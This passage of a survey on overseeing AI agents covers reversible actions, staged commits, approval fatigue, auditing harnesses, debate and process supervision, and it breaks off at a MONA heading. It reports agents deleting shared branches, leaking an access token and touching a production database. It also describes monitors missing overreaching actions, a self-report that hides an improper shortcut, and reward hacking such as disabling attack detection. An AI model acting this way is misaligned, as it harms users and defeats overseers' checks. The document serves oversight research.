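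An email is reversible while it is in the outbox, because the agent can delete it without consequences. Once it has arrived, it may no longer be reversible. A correction may help, but the recipient may already have read the message and acted on it.

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can call, 62% as having no effect and 21% as irreversible. These labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI system's help, 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft and 67 were more severe. Some differences came from unclear assumptions, such as whether an outsider might have seen the change.

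Experiments also showed that a tool's name isn't enough to classify an action. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor was lost in all three. *Revisable by Design* assigns each task a reversibility ratio between 0 and 1, which depends on the task's tools and is known before work begins. These experiments suggest that this ratio can only be provisional.

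### Sandboxes and dry runs

An agent can test a risky action before taking it. In a sandbox, it acts on a copy of the real system. In a dry run, the real service reports what a command would do without doing it, for example by listing the files it would delete.

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, proposed an early system of this kind for language models. They argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than the code that will carry it out. GoEX therefore lets the model act first and gives the user a way to undo it. For a database, it works like this:

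1. The model writes a command and a second command to undo it.
2. The model also writes a small imitation of the database, because copying the real one would be expensive.
3. GoEX runs both commands on the imitation, in an isolated container, and compares the result with the starting state.
4. The user sees the outcome of the test and decides whether to keep or undo the change.

Alternatively, GoEX can use the database's own transactions, which keep changes provisional until the user accepts them. This gives a stronger guarantee but slows the database down. For actions without an undo, GoEX limits the damage by restricting which accounts the model can use. The paper presents a design but reports no measurements of how often it works.

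A test on an imitation covers only what the imitation's author knew to include. A model that didn't know about the duplicate customer IDs would probably build a database without any, and an undo command that confuses two customers would pass the test. For the migration task, a recent copy of the real data is a much better sandbox, though it can't show how 40,000 people will react to an email.

### Snapshots and environments that cannot be saved

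An agent that takes a snapshot before acting can return to the earlier state, as ToolMaker does with its container. This works well while nobody else changes the environment. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let someone else edit it afterwards, and then tried to remove only the agent's edit.

| Method | Later edit in another paragraph | Later edit on the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole snapshot | Later work lost | Later work lost |
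| Restore only if the file is unchanged | Stops; later work kept | Stops; later work kept |
| Merge the two sets of changes | Agent's edit removed; later work kept | Stops; later work kept |

Similarly, dropping a database table that the agent had created erased a row that someone had since added to it. A check that compares the restored state only with the starting state would count this as a success.

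Restoring an agent's own memory to an earlier point can lead it to repeat an action that cannot be undone. If it has sent an email since that point, for example, it may send the email again. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes systems that prevent this by recording irreversible effects or by giving the restored agent a saved reply instead of repeating the call.

Sometimes the state of an environment can't be saved. Li and Tao (2026) explain in *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* that this rules out beam search and tree search, which try several next steps from the same point and so need to return to it. Without a saved state, an agent can only make complete attempts from the beginning.

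On Terminal-Bench, Claude Haiku 3.5 solved 7.9% of tasks in one attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 23.6% at least once, and 25.8% when later attempts began with lessons from earlier ones. The difference between those two results is too small to be significant. Both methods rely on the benchmark to provide a fresh environment for each attempt, which a company with one customer database can't do. Li and Tao treat containers as impossible to save, but ToolMaker reloads saved ones, so the limit sometimes comes from the software around the agent.

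Few systems for agents with lasting memory can roll back changes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found a rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works. Some of these only correct their own stored facts, so even fewer can undo effects on the outside world.

### Compensating actions

When an agent can't restore the earlier state, it may be able to make up for the change, for instance by refunding a payment. Database researchers proposed a pattern called a saga for this in 1987. Each step T comes with a compensating step C. If the fourth step fails, the system runs

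T₁, T₂, T₃, C₃, C₂, C₁

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts the pattern to groups of language-model agents. The system records what each step did and which other steps depend on it, to work out what to cancel. If a flight booking fails, the system cancels the hotel and train bookings that went with it. Separate agents check the plan against its original constraints.

The SagaLLM experiments covered only planning in text. In one, a family had to reorganise Thanksgiving dinner after a flight delay, and Claude 3.7 produced a schedule that left the oven unattended. SagaLLM kept the constraints in a separate record to avoid such mistakes. The test supports keeping that record but provides little evidence about cancelling real bookings, which may involve fees or deadlines.

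*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) checks whether an action can be undone before the agent takes it. People list in advance which actions undo which others and give each a score from 0 to 1. Before a call that changes something, POLAR searches the list for a sequence of actions that would reverse it. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the call if that score is below 0.8 or no sequence exists.

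Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. POLAR raised the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models scored 0.11 to 0.18 higher on airline tasks, but the two strongest scored lower, and most models scored lower on shop tasks. The score measures completed tasks, so it doesn't show how much harm POLAR prevented. A strict veto would also make the migration task impossible to finish, because it would block both the emails and the deletion.

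### Staged commits

Compensation comes too late for an email, but an agent can prepare one without sending it. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, built a system that holds such actions back:

1. A wrapper around each tool records what a call reads and changes, and whether anyone can reverse its effect.
2. Reversible calls run immediately. If the agent sends an email, the wrapper holds it and replies that the email is in the queue.
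3. When the agent finishes this part of the task, the orchestrator seals the list of actions so that the agent can't add more.
4. Atomix waits until no earlier work can still change the same data, then runs any final check the developer has supplied.
5. If everything is in order, Atomix releases the email. Otherwise it discards the email and compensates for the reversible calls, starting with the latest.

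The researchers set up 500 cases in which an email should not go out, for reasons such as a failed tool, outdated data or a veto from the final check.

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensate after a failure | 400 |
| Return to a saved state and retry | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with email in the wrong class | 300 |

Every method also delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. Two older database techniques matched Atomix's zero, but they needed more code for the email tool. The last row shows how much the results depend on the labels, and Waghmare and Sufi's review suggests that people will often disagree about how to label actions.

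The system lets an overseer check whether an email is correct before anyone outside sees it, but doesn't check this itself. It also can't make several irreversible actions succeed or fail together. If the mail service breaks down after sending 12,000 of 40,000 emails, the agent needs a record of which customers have received one, or a retry will send 12,000 duplicates.

Designers disagree about how much work to validate before releasing its external effects. *Cordon* (2026) holds external effects until it has validated the whole task. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies a similar rule to each cycle of exploring, acting and checking. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend holding effects back one phase of work at a time. Working by phase is more practical for the migration task, because the agent can't learn which email addresses no longer work until it has sent something.

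### How people use approvals

A person can also approve an action just before it happens. Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence on how this works in practice, mainly from Claude Code, which by default requires approval before running commands or changing files.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million tool calls by its customers' agents. About 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a 200-step task would include one or two. But Claude classified each call in isolation, without knowing what happened next, and almost half of the calls were for software engineering.

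A rule can require approval much more often than that. Waghmare and Sufi applied theirs to 1,209 attack-free runs recorded in tests of agents doing everyday jobs. It would have required approval for 1,904 of 8,761 calls, or about one in five. The rule also covers actions that are reversible at a cost, and the tests involved more messages and bookings than programming does.

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approve every action in about 20% of sessions. After 750 sessions, the figure exceeds 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each action to watching and stepping in, and argues against rules that would require approval for every action.

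Relying on interruptions makes sense for programming, where a user can stop the agent and revert its changes. Interruptions are much less useful for an irreversible action, which may be over before anyone can react. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

Frequent approval requests can weaken oversight. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of them and over time stop paying close attention, which the company calls approval fatigue. The 93% doesn't prove inattention, since most of the commands may have been fine. But someone who has just approved 50 harmless commands can easily miss that the next one deletes a database.

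Auto mode gives most of these decisions to a second model. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decisions. In tests, it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic says auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

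Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, reports that the model reviewing its agents' actions blocks about 4% of them. Only about 7% of conversations with this review interrupt the user, partly because the agent can often find a safer way to continue after a block. The company's figures measure how often the model intervenes, not how many dangerous actions it misses.

### Deleted branches at Anthropic

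Anthropic's internal log of agents' mistakes includes an entry about an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches, which are separate lines of work on a software project, from a shared server. In an example adapted from the log, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent lists the branches on the server, selects those whose names match a pattern, and issues a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

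The agent had permission to delete branches and was trying to help, but neither fact made the deletion reversible. The team could recover the branches only if a colleague still had a copy, which the agent couldn't tell from the server. A dry run that listed the branches with the prompt "Delete these from the shared server?" would have exposed the misunderstanding. Other entries include an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and an attempt to run migrations on a production database.

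### Gates in the migration task

Before the emails go out, the following should be true:

1. The new database contains all 40,000 customers, and billing works with it. Otherwise the email may announce a change that hasn't happened.
2. The overseer has approved the wording, including any prices and dates.
3. A program has generated every message without sending it and has matched each address by company and ID together. No message contains another customer's details.
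4. The business has decided whether a customer with two accounts should receive one email or two.
5. The mailing program records each delivery, so that a retry skips customers who already have the email.

The approval request should show the number of recipients, the final text and a few example recipients, including customers whose IDs clash. The approval covers only that exact mailing, so the agent has to ask again if the text or the recipient list changes.

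The agent can then send 200 emails and wait a day before sending the rest. A mistake would reach 200 people instead of 40,000, which lowers ρ. But a random sample of 200 has about a one-in-five chance of missing all 312 customers in the fifth batch whose IDs clashed with earlier ones, so the full dry run is still necessary.

For the old database, the agent can make the deletion reversible first:

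1. Copy the database to separate storage that the agent can't alter afterwards, and restore the copy on a test machine to make sure it works.
2. Compare every customer record in the old and new databases, including the 312.
3. Block all access to the old database and wait for a full month of billing. Anything that still depends on it will fail visibly, and an administrator can restore access within minutes.
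4. Ask the overseer to approve the deletion, naming the database and showing the results of the first three steps.
5. Delete the database but keep the separate copy.

This requires some storage and adds a month's delay. If someone later notices that a record is missing, the company can recover it from the copy. Deleting that copy is then the irreversible step, and it needs its own approval.

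## Checking each subtask and the combined result

The gates before the emails and the deletion are only as reliable as the checks they depend on. The agent that did the work, a second model, a test that runs against the environment, or a person can check whether a batch of records, a change to the billing code, or the whole migration is right.

### Four sources of a verdict

Suppose the agent got past the clashing customer IDs by letting its script overwrite existing records. The fifth batch went through, and 312 customers from the first four batches disappeared. The chance of noticing depends on what each checker looks at:

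| Source of the verdict | What it draws on | Verdict after the fifth batch |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | Its memory of the work | "All 5,000 records copied", which is true |
| A second model | The trajectory | Finds the fault if it realises why changing "insert" to "overwrite" matters |
| A test of the batch | The 5,000 records and their originals | Pass |
| A test of the whole database | A count of all customers | Fail, with 24,688 instead of 25,000 |
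| A person | A summary, plus whatever they decide to open | Finds the fault if they remember that the company once bought a competitor |

Figures on how often each source misses errors are incomplete. They also come from different tasks and cover different mistakes, so they can't be used to rank the sources.

The evidence on agents' own reports comes mostly from individual cases. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to standardise a document's heading styles using the word processor. The agent instead edited the underlying file directly and stopped after seeing that the headings looked right, but the benchmark gave it a score of zero.

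Researchers have measured some error rates for cases where a second model checks an agent's work, though from small samples. Claude Code's auto mode missed about one in six overreaching actions, and researchers disagreed with about one in five verdicts from the model that checked web agents' subgoals.

A test clearly passes or fails, but it checks only what its author included. For example, separate tests of two agents' changes were weak evidence that the combined code worked.

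The hardest miss rate to find is that of people overseeing agents. Claude Code's approval rate doesn't show how many requests users should have refused, and people often disagree about the same evidence, as Ought's judges did.

It makes sense to use each source for the questions it can answer. A program should compare records and totals. A second model can read the trajectory for side effects that no test covers, and a person should decide what the business wants. The agent's own report is useful mainly for locating the evidence.

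### Auditing each change to the environment

LongHorizon-Harness, the system that Ma and colleagues built, never accepts an agent's word that a subtask is finished. It treats a long task as a series of changes to the environment and audits each one before the next begins. Each round works as follows:

1. A manager reads a list of requirements, files and known facts, each marked as completed, pending, blocked or untrusted. It picks one subtask and writes a contract with a goal, acceptance criteria and limits. The manager has no tools, so it can't look at the environment itself.
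2. An executor starts with a fresh context, does the subtask and writes a report. It has up to 30 minutes.
3. An auditor, also with a fresh context, inspects the environment using read-only tools. It receives the contract and the executor's report, but not the trajectory. It decides whether the subtask is complete and, separately, whether anything looks improper, such as a forbidden deletion.
4. The manager updates the list. It can mark an item as completed only if a clean audit supports it. The next round then begins, up to a maximum of 25.

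In one task, an agent had to save screenshots of several views in a program that schedules data jobs. One file was named for the timeline view but showed a different view, so a check that the file existed would have passed. The auditor opened the image and rejected it, and the manager created a subtask to capture the timeline view.

Ma and colleagues compared the system with a single agent running the same model:

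| Benchmark | Model | Single agent | With the harness | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench (desktop and command line) | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8% | 80.7% | 2.3 times as many |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7% | 77.2% | 24% fewer |
| OSWorld 2.0 (desktop) | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 8.3% | 3.6 times as many output tokens |
| OSWorld 2.0, 34 tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.6% | 35.3% | – |

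The Terminal-Bench result is the most convincing. Both versions used the same agent program, hidden tests determined the scores, and the harness scored higher with fewer tokens. WeaveBench shows a much larger gain, but another model, Claude Opus 4.7, assigned the scores. On OSWorld the comparison is uneven because the single agent could use only the screen, mouse and keyboard, while the harness also had a command line. With Opus, the harness completed eight tasks that the single agent had not, but failed three of the seven that the single agent had completed. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

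The experiments also don't show how much the audits contributed, because the harness adds fresh contexts, an explicit list of requirements and an auditor together, and Ma and colleagues report no version with one of these removed. This would be useful to know, since the auditor used between 19% and 38% of the tokens.

On Terminal-Bench, success rose from 59% to 89% in system administration tasks, where an auditor can check whether a program is installed or a service is running. It fell from 79% to 67% in data science and from 92% to 75% in mathematics. Each group had only 12 to 27 runs, but the pattern fits Ma and colleagues' explanation that some tasks depend on thresholds or conventions that nobody can find by inspecting the environment. If the manager misreads such a task, the auditor may confidently confirm a wrong answer.

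The auditor sees the environment only as the executor left it, so it may miss an action that leaves no trace there, such as a message to an outside service. It also checks the work after the executor has acted, which is too late to stop the customer emails unless the contract covers only preparing them. The manager can stop to ask the user for permission, but only if it recognises that permission is needed.

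### Agreeing on what counts as right

An auditor needs something to compare the work with, and the user's request is often too vague. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to fix this before the work begins. It asks the user many small questions to turn a request like "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform" into a detailed requirements document.

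The system first draws up a tree of topics, with broad areas such as core functions at the top and specific decisions below. For each decision at the bottom of the tree, it asks the user to choose between options or rank them. The user can also answer that they don't care or don't know. The system then summarises the user's preference, adds it to the earlier ones, and revises the rest of the tree. Once it has covered every topic, a model writes the document.

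To test this, Zhou and colleagues had models write requirements documents for 37 real websites and treated these as what the user wanted. A model playing a non-expert user had access to the hidden document and answered the questions. Another model then counted how many of the hidden requirements appeared in the result.

| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no questions | Free-form chat | Tree of choices |
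|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 50% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 57% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46% | 36% | 55% |

The paper's headline 54% improvement is relative to free-form chat and was measured with Gemini. With Claude, the tree scored only two points higher than a coding tool that asked no questions. In a test with GPT-5, replacing open questions with choices improved the section on core functions by 4.7% over chat. Adding the tree raised the gain to 11.7%, so carrying earlier answers forward seems to help.

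The websites built from these documents improved too. A model judge found that they met 66% of the requirements, compared with 34% when the system had asked no questions.

The simulated user makes the problem easier because it has a complete written description of what it wants, while a real customer may discover only halfway through that they have no opinion, or two conflicting ones. One real non-expert tried the system on ten cases, and the scores also rose as they answered more questions. Zhou and colleagues warn that an early misunderstanding can spread through the tree, and they don't intend the method for safety-critical work.

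They also trained a smaller model to ask better questions by penalising it whenever the user answered "don't care". This raised its average score only from 52.7% to 53.6%. Adding an expert's evaluation of the documents raised it to 55.9%.

For the migration task, the same approach could settle in advance whether a customer with two accounts gets one email or two, and how long billing may be offline. Each answer becomes an acceptance criterion. Nobody knew about the clashing IDs yet, so the approach couldn't have identified them in advance. The tree would therefore have to stay open to changes while the agent works.

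### When each expert can judge only a part

Sometimes no one person knows enough to say whether an answer is right. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to use experts who can only rule out answers in their own field. For instance, a heart specialist may not know what illness a patient has, but can say that it isn't a heart condition.

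Suppose an agent sorts failed payments by whether the database, the billing code, the payment provider or the customer's bank caused the failure. A different team understands each of these. For every failed payment, the overseer picks one of the four teams at random and asks only whether the fault was in the part that team understands. If the team says yes, the overseer knows the right answer, and if it says no, the overseer can rule out one of the four causes.

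The refusals are enough to estimate how often the agent is right. If it named the true cause, it can't have named the team that correctly said no. If it named a wrong cause, there is a one-in-three chance that the team that said no is the one it blamed. With K possible causes, let A be the agent's accuracy and q the share of refusals in which the agent had blamed some other team. Then

q = A + (1 − A) · (K − 2)/(K − 1)

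which rearranges to

A = (K − 1) · q − (K − 2)

If the agent avoids the rejected cause 90% of the time, its accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%.

A refusal carries less information than a full answer, so the overseer needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many refusals to get an equally precise estimate, where K is the number of options and A is the agent's accuracy. In this example, 386 refusals give an estimate as precise as 100 full answers. With 16 options and an agent that is right 20% of the time, the overseer would need 71 times as many refusals as full answers.

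Yin and colleagues tested the method on existing multiple-choice questions. On medical abstracts, the estimated accuracy was 68.8% from refusals and 70.4% from full answers. On financial reports from 16 industries, it was 26.6% from refusals and 21.7% from full answers, and the estimates varied much more between runs. The estimates were good enough to guide a program that searches for better ways to arrange agents. But the researchers generated the refusals from the answer keys and asked no real experts, who would sometimes be wrong or unsure where their field ends.

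The method estimates an agent's average accuracy over many similar cases, so it can't be used to approve a single migration. It also relies on one of the listed options being right. If three teams correctly say no, the fourth must be responsible. An agent's task has no such guarantee, and every team can truthfully say that its part works even when the whole system doesn't.

### Why good parts can make a bad whole

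If every subtask passes its check, the overseer knows that c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₙ are all true. The task is right only if these facts together imply the goal:

c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ … ∧ cₙ ⇒ G

Checking the parts more carefully does nothing to establish this implication. It can fail in several ways.

The plan may be missing a subtask. Suppose the finance department has a program that reads the old database once a month to work out sales tax. If nobody mentioned it, no subtask covers it and no check will catch the omission. The manager in LongHorizon-Harness compares its list with the original request every round, which helps with forgotten requirements. But that comparison wouldn't reveal this subtask, because the request to move customer records and update billing doesn't mention sales tax.

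Two correct parts may also handle the data passed between them differently, for example by using different units for a price. Merge tests catch such a mismatch only if someone thought to check for it.

Small effects can also add up. Suppose the overseer accepts any change to the billing code that slows the nightly run by 5% or less. Twelve such changes can make the run take 80% longer (1.05¹² ≈ 1.80). A five-hour run would then take nine hours and still be going when the office opens, even though every change passed. The overseer therefore has to limit the total slowdown.

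Finally, the checkers may share a blind spot. Suppose two checkers each miss a fraction p of faults, and let s be the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss a fault is

p² + s · p(1 − p)

If two checkers each miss 10% of faults and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss 1% of faults. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 5.5%. If they always miss the same faults, both will miss 10%, so the second checker adds nothing. In most of Ma and colleagues' tests, one model played the manager, executor and auditor. The auditor also judged the work against the manager's contract, so if the manager misread the task, the mistake could affect all three roles. A second check is more useful if it draws on different evidence. Running real invoices through the billing code, for example, will probably add more than asking another copy of the same model to read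 it.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In all of these cases, someone who looked in the right place could find the fault. But sometimes neither the overseer nor the models know where to look, even if they know a fault exists.

This came up in research on debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judges a small part of the argument. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests in which people played the debaters. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a wrong answer in which nearly every step was true. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was false but couldn't say which step was wrong. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

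Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it has factors without revealing them. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this claim in two:

- It has no factor smaller than X.
- It has no factor larger than X.

At least one of these claims must be false, but a debater who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. Splitting each half again makes the false claim harder to find, because almost every small range really does contain no factor.

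The judge can't simply reject any argument that the other side says contains a flaw, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, honest argument. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who vouches for it, and another who says there must be a mistake somewhere. The judge can rarely tell the two cases apart by checking a few steps, because almost every step is true in both. If one of 1,000 steps is false, checking 50 at random finds it only 5% of the time.

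Barnes and Christiano thought the RSA argument would be easy to recognise as suspicious. But they could also build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying, and these looked much like honest arguments. They didn't systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws. They concluded that an overseer can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search, or so robust that a few errors wouldn't change the conclusion. They expected iterated amplification to have the same limitation. If the overseer splits a question into subquestions that the model can't reliably answer, each answer may look plausible even though the combined answer is wrong.

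Agents can often avoid the problem by testing the conclusion directly. For example, an agent has checked each of the 300 company programs that share one network address and found no sign that it uses the old database. But the database's log shows a monthly connection from that address that isn't billing, so at least one of the 300 findings is wrong, even though each is very likely right. Blocking access for a month before the deletion tests whether anything still depends on the database, and would expose the sales tax program without anyone having to look for the wrong finding.

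This works because blocking access is easy to reverse. Nobody can check in the same way whether a mailing will upset customers or whether a design will still be sound in five years, so the overseer can judge such claims only by the arguments given for them.

### The prover-estimator protocol

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One model, the prover, makes a claim and splits it into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only assigns each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim and labels its estimate too high or too low. The prover splits that subclaim in the same way, and the process repeats until a human judges the last one. The prover gains if it was right about the direction of the error and loses if it was wrong.

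Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither model knows which. The estimator rates each one 90% likely. It can also report that one of the ten must be false, because it gives probabilities for combinations as well as single subclaims. If the prover picks one and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time:

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

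So hiding the flaw earns the prover nothing. By contrast, if the estimator puts a low probability on a true claim, an honest prover can challenge that estimate and pursue the disagreement through further rounds until a human settles it. The rewards grow each round, so winning at the end outweighs earlier losses.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can hold off a dishonest prover, on average, without needing vastly more computation than the prover uses. The proof that an honest prover can win needs two further assumptions:

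- The prover can correctly answer every subclaim in at least one way of splitting the problem.
- That split is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cause only small doubts about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most λ · ε, for some modest λ.

The paper's example of a stable claim is that most studies support a drug. If two-thirds of the studies support it, a quarter of those supporting studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so λ is 4. An argument that fails if any of its q steps fails has λ = q, so a 200-step chain has λ = 200.

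Repeatedly halving such a chain keeps λ at 2 for each split but takes about eight levels. The guaranteed reward for an honest prover is then only 1/2⁹, or about 0.002, which would be hard to detect in training. Splitting into more pieces at once sharply raises the bound on the estimator's computation, which grows with 2³ᑫ. For ten subclaims, that factor alone is about a billion.

When either assumption fails, the protocol tends to reject true claims rather than accept false ones. This is the safer mistake, but an overseer could end up refusing a lot of sound work. The guarantee is also an average over many questions, so it doesn't rule out a rare, disastrous error. It treats the human's judgment at the lowest level as correct. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability incorrectly.

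The protocol therefore solves part of the problem Barnes and Christiano described, for arguments that don't depend on any single step. Most agent tasks depend on individual steps, since one wrong command can ruin the whole task. But an overseer can make the final verdict more stable by using overlapping checks, so that one faulty check doesn't decide the outcome. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a programmer who supplies enough tests that the code is probably right even if some tests are weak.

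### Acceptance checks for the migration task

The agent or the overseer should write the checks for each part before work on it begins:

| Part | Check | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion rules | Convert 50 difficult customers, such as those with two accounts, and compare them with results written in advance | A person writes the expected results and a program compares them |
| Each batch of records | Compare all 5,000 records with the originals, and confirm that nothing outside the batch has changed | A program |
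| Billing code | Run last month's invoices through the old and new code, and compare each customer's total and charge date | A program, with a second model reading the changes |
| Emails | Generate every message without sending it, and match each address by company and ID | A program, with a person approving the text |

The requirement that nothing outside the batch has changed would catch the overwritten customers at once.

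The checks on the whole come after the parts are finished and before any email goes out:

1. Stop all changes to both databases for an hour and compare every customer. All 40,000 should appear exactly once, with the same details.
2. List everything that has connected to the old database in the past year, and confirm that someone has moved or retired each program.
3. Run next month's billing on both systems without charging anyone. Compare the charges and the time each run takes.
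4. Follow 20 customers from their record to their next invoice and their email, and confirm that all three agree.
5. Give the original request and the finished system to a person or model that did none of the work and hasn't seen the plan. They list what the request requires and look for evidence of each item.

These checks overlap on purpose. A wrong price could show up in the comparison of databases, the billing run or the 20 customers.

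One fault passes every check in the table. The agent copies the second batch on Monday, and all 5,000 records match. On Tuesday a customer in that batch cancels her subscription on the company's website, which still uses the old database. On Thursday the company is ready to switch to the new database, which still lists her as active. The billing code reproduces last month's invoices correctly, because she was a customer last month. Her email has the right name and address. After the switch, the company would charge her for a subscription she has cancelled.

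Each part of the work was correct when the agent checked it, but the plan had no subtask for changes that customers make during the migration. If 1% of customers change something that week, 400 records are out of date. The comparison with both databases closed to changes finds all of these records, and the trial run of next month's billing finds those that affect a charge. The agent then has to copy the missing changes while both databases are still closed to everyone else, and run the comparison again.

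## Training an agent on approval of single steps

The comparison of old and new records at the end of the migration task could also help train the agent. In reinforcement learning, a model acts, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward. A developer could have the agent migrate thousands of practice databases and reward every run in which the records match. But the agent could also earn that reward by making the comparison easier to pass, perhaps with an action it took a hundred steps earlier. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means behaviour that scores well but that the designers would reject if they understood it.

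Some results also arrive too late to train on, such as whether customers have left a year later. Christiano proposes that the overseer predict each action's consequences, judge how good they would be, and immediately reward the action on that basis. He saw no real alternative, since no agent can learn by waiting 40 years for each outcome. The agent's long-term judgement can then be only about as good as the overseer's.

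Christiano would let the overseer see an action's short-term effects before rating it. He also suggested comparing two actions instead of scoring each one. Suppose someone wants to know whether a cup of coffee would improve Alice's life. If they separately estimate her happiness in a year with and without the coffee, then subtract, the errors in the two estimates will be much larger than the difference. Asking directly which outcome is better avoids much of that error.

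### The two objectives

Let s_i be the situation at step i, a_i the action and r the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximises

r(s_i, a_i) + E[γ · r(s_{i+1}, a_{i+1}) + γ² · r(s_{i+2}, a_{i+2}) + …]

where E is the expected value and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Training on approval replaces everything after the first term with the overseer's rating A of how much the action helps the rest of the task:

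r(s_i, a_i) + A(s_i, a_i)

Suppose the agent in the migration task first writes the program that compares the records, then writes the conversion script. The overseer rates the comparison program, and the script earns a reward if the comparison passes. With invented numbers and γ = 1:

| First step | Rating of the first step | Expected reward for the script | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare every customer | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
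| Compare ten easy customers | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Ordinary training favours the weak comparison, because 1.5 is more than 1.4. Training on approval uses only the ratings for the first step, so it favours the thorough comparison. The overseer doesn't have to realise that the weak comparison is a trick, as long as they rate it lower.

Amplification can supply the ratings, because it can treat "How good is this step?" like any other question. The overseer can ask copies of the model which faults the comparison would miss, or what else uses the table the agent wants to change, and combine the answers into a rating. The overseer therefore improves as the model does. However, these ratings take a lot of compute. Christiano's rule of thumb is that if a rating takes ten times as much compute as the agent's own step, the overseer can rate fewer than one step in ten. The agent must then also learn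 from unrated steps.

### Ought's case for supervising process

Ought (2022) argued for judging a system by how it works rather than by what it achieves. In a process-based system, people understand how the task divides into parts and directly supervise the reasoning in each part. An outcome-based system is instead trained as a whole to improve the final result.

People already rely on process when they can't observe outcomes. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly because they understood the plan and its parts, not because they had watched similar telescopes unfold. With outcome-based training, an AI system that advises on business decisions would learn to copy decisions that turned out to make money, while with process-based training it would learn to copy those that looked good in advance to a supervisor with good tools for evaluating them.

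Ought prefers supervising process because it works for tasks whose outcomes are slow or impossible to measure, such as long-range forecasting and policy, and because it gives the system no outcome measure to game. But the approach depends on the factored cognition hypothesis, that long tasks can be divided into short parts that make sense on their own, which Ought's earlier experiments had not settled.

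Ought also admits that competition favours training on outcomes. Training the whole system on one measure will almost always improve that measure, but the parts then lose their separate meanings. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way replaced more structured ones.

Rating individual steps has improved performance, at least in mathematics. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reported that a reward model trained on step ratings was much more reliable than one trained on final answers. OpenAI said it didn't know how far this would apply to other subjects, and an agent's commands are harder to judge than the lines of a proof.

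### Actions the overseer does not understand

An agent may discover that an action works even though no one can explain why. Christiano thought that people rely on such unexplained regularities all the time. If the overseer approves only what they understand, the agent will never use these regularities and will lose out to agents trained on results.

In an online discussion, another researcher asked why the overseer couldn't just approve an action after seeing that it works. Christiano replied that accepting "well it worked, didn't it?" brings back the original danger, because the agent may know why the action is bad even though it looks good. For instance, if someone wants an AI system to protect them from attack and rewards it whenever no attack appears to have happened, the system can earn the reward by disabling whatever would have detected one.

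Christiano's preferred solution is an overseer who knows everything the agent knows. Amplification is supposed to provide one, but he doubted it would always keep up with the agent. By the time an amplified overseer can follow the reasoning behind one action, the agent may have found others that need still more sophisticated reasoning. He also conceded that the overseer can't entirely avoid relying on experience. "Actions like this have worked before" is sometimes a good reason to approve an action, but approving it for that reason carries some of the same risk, even if the overseer never looks at the result of the action they are rating.

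### How MONA works

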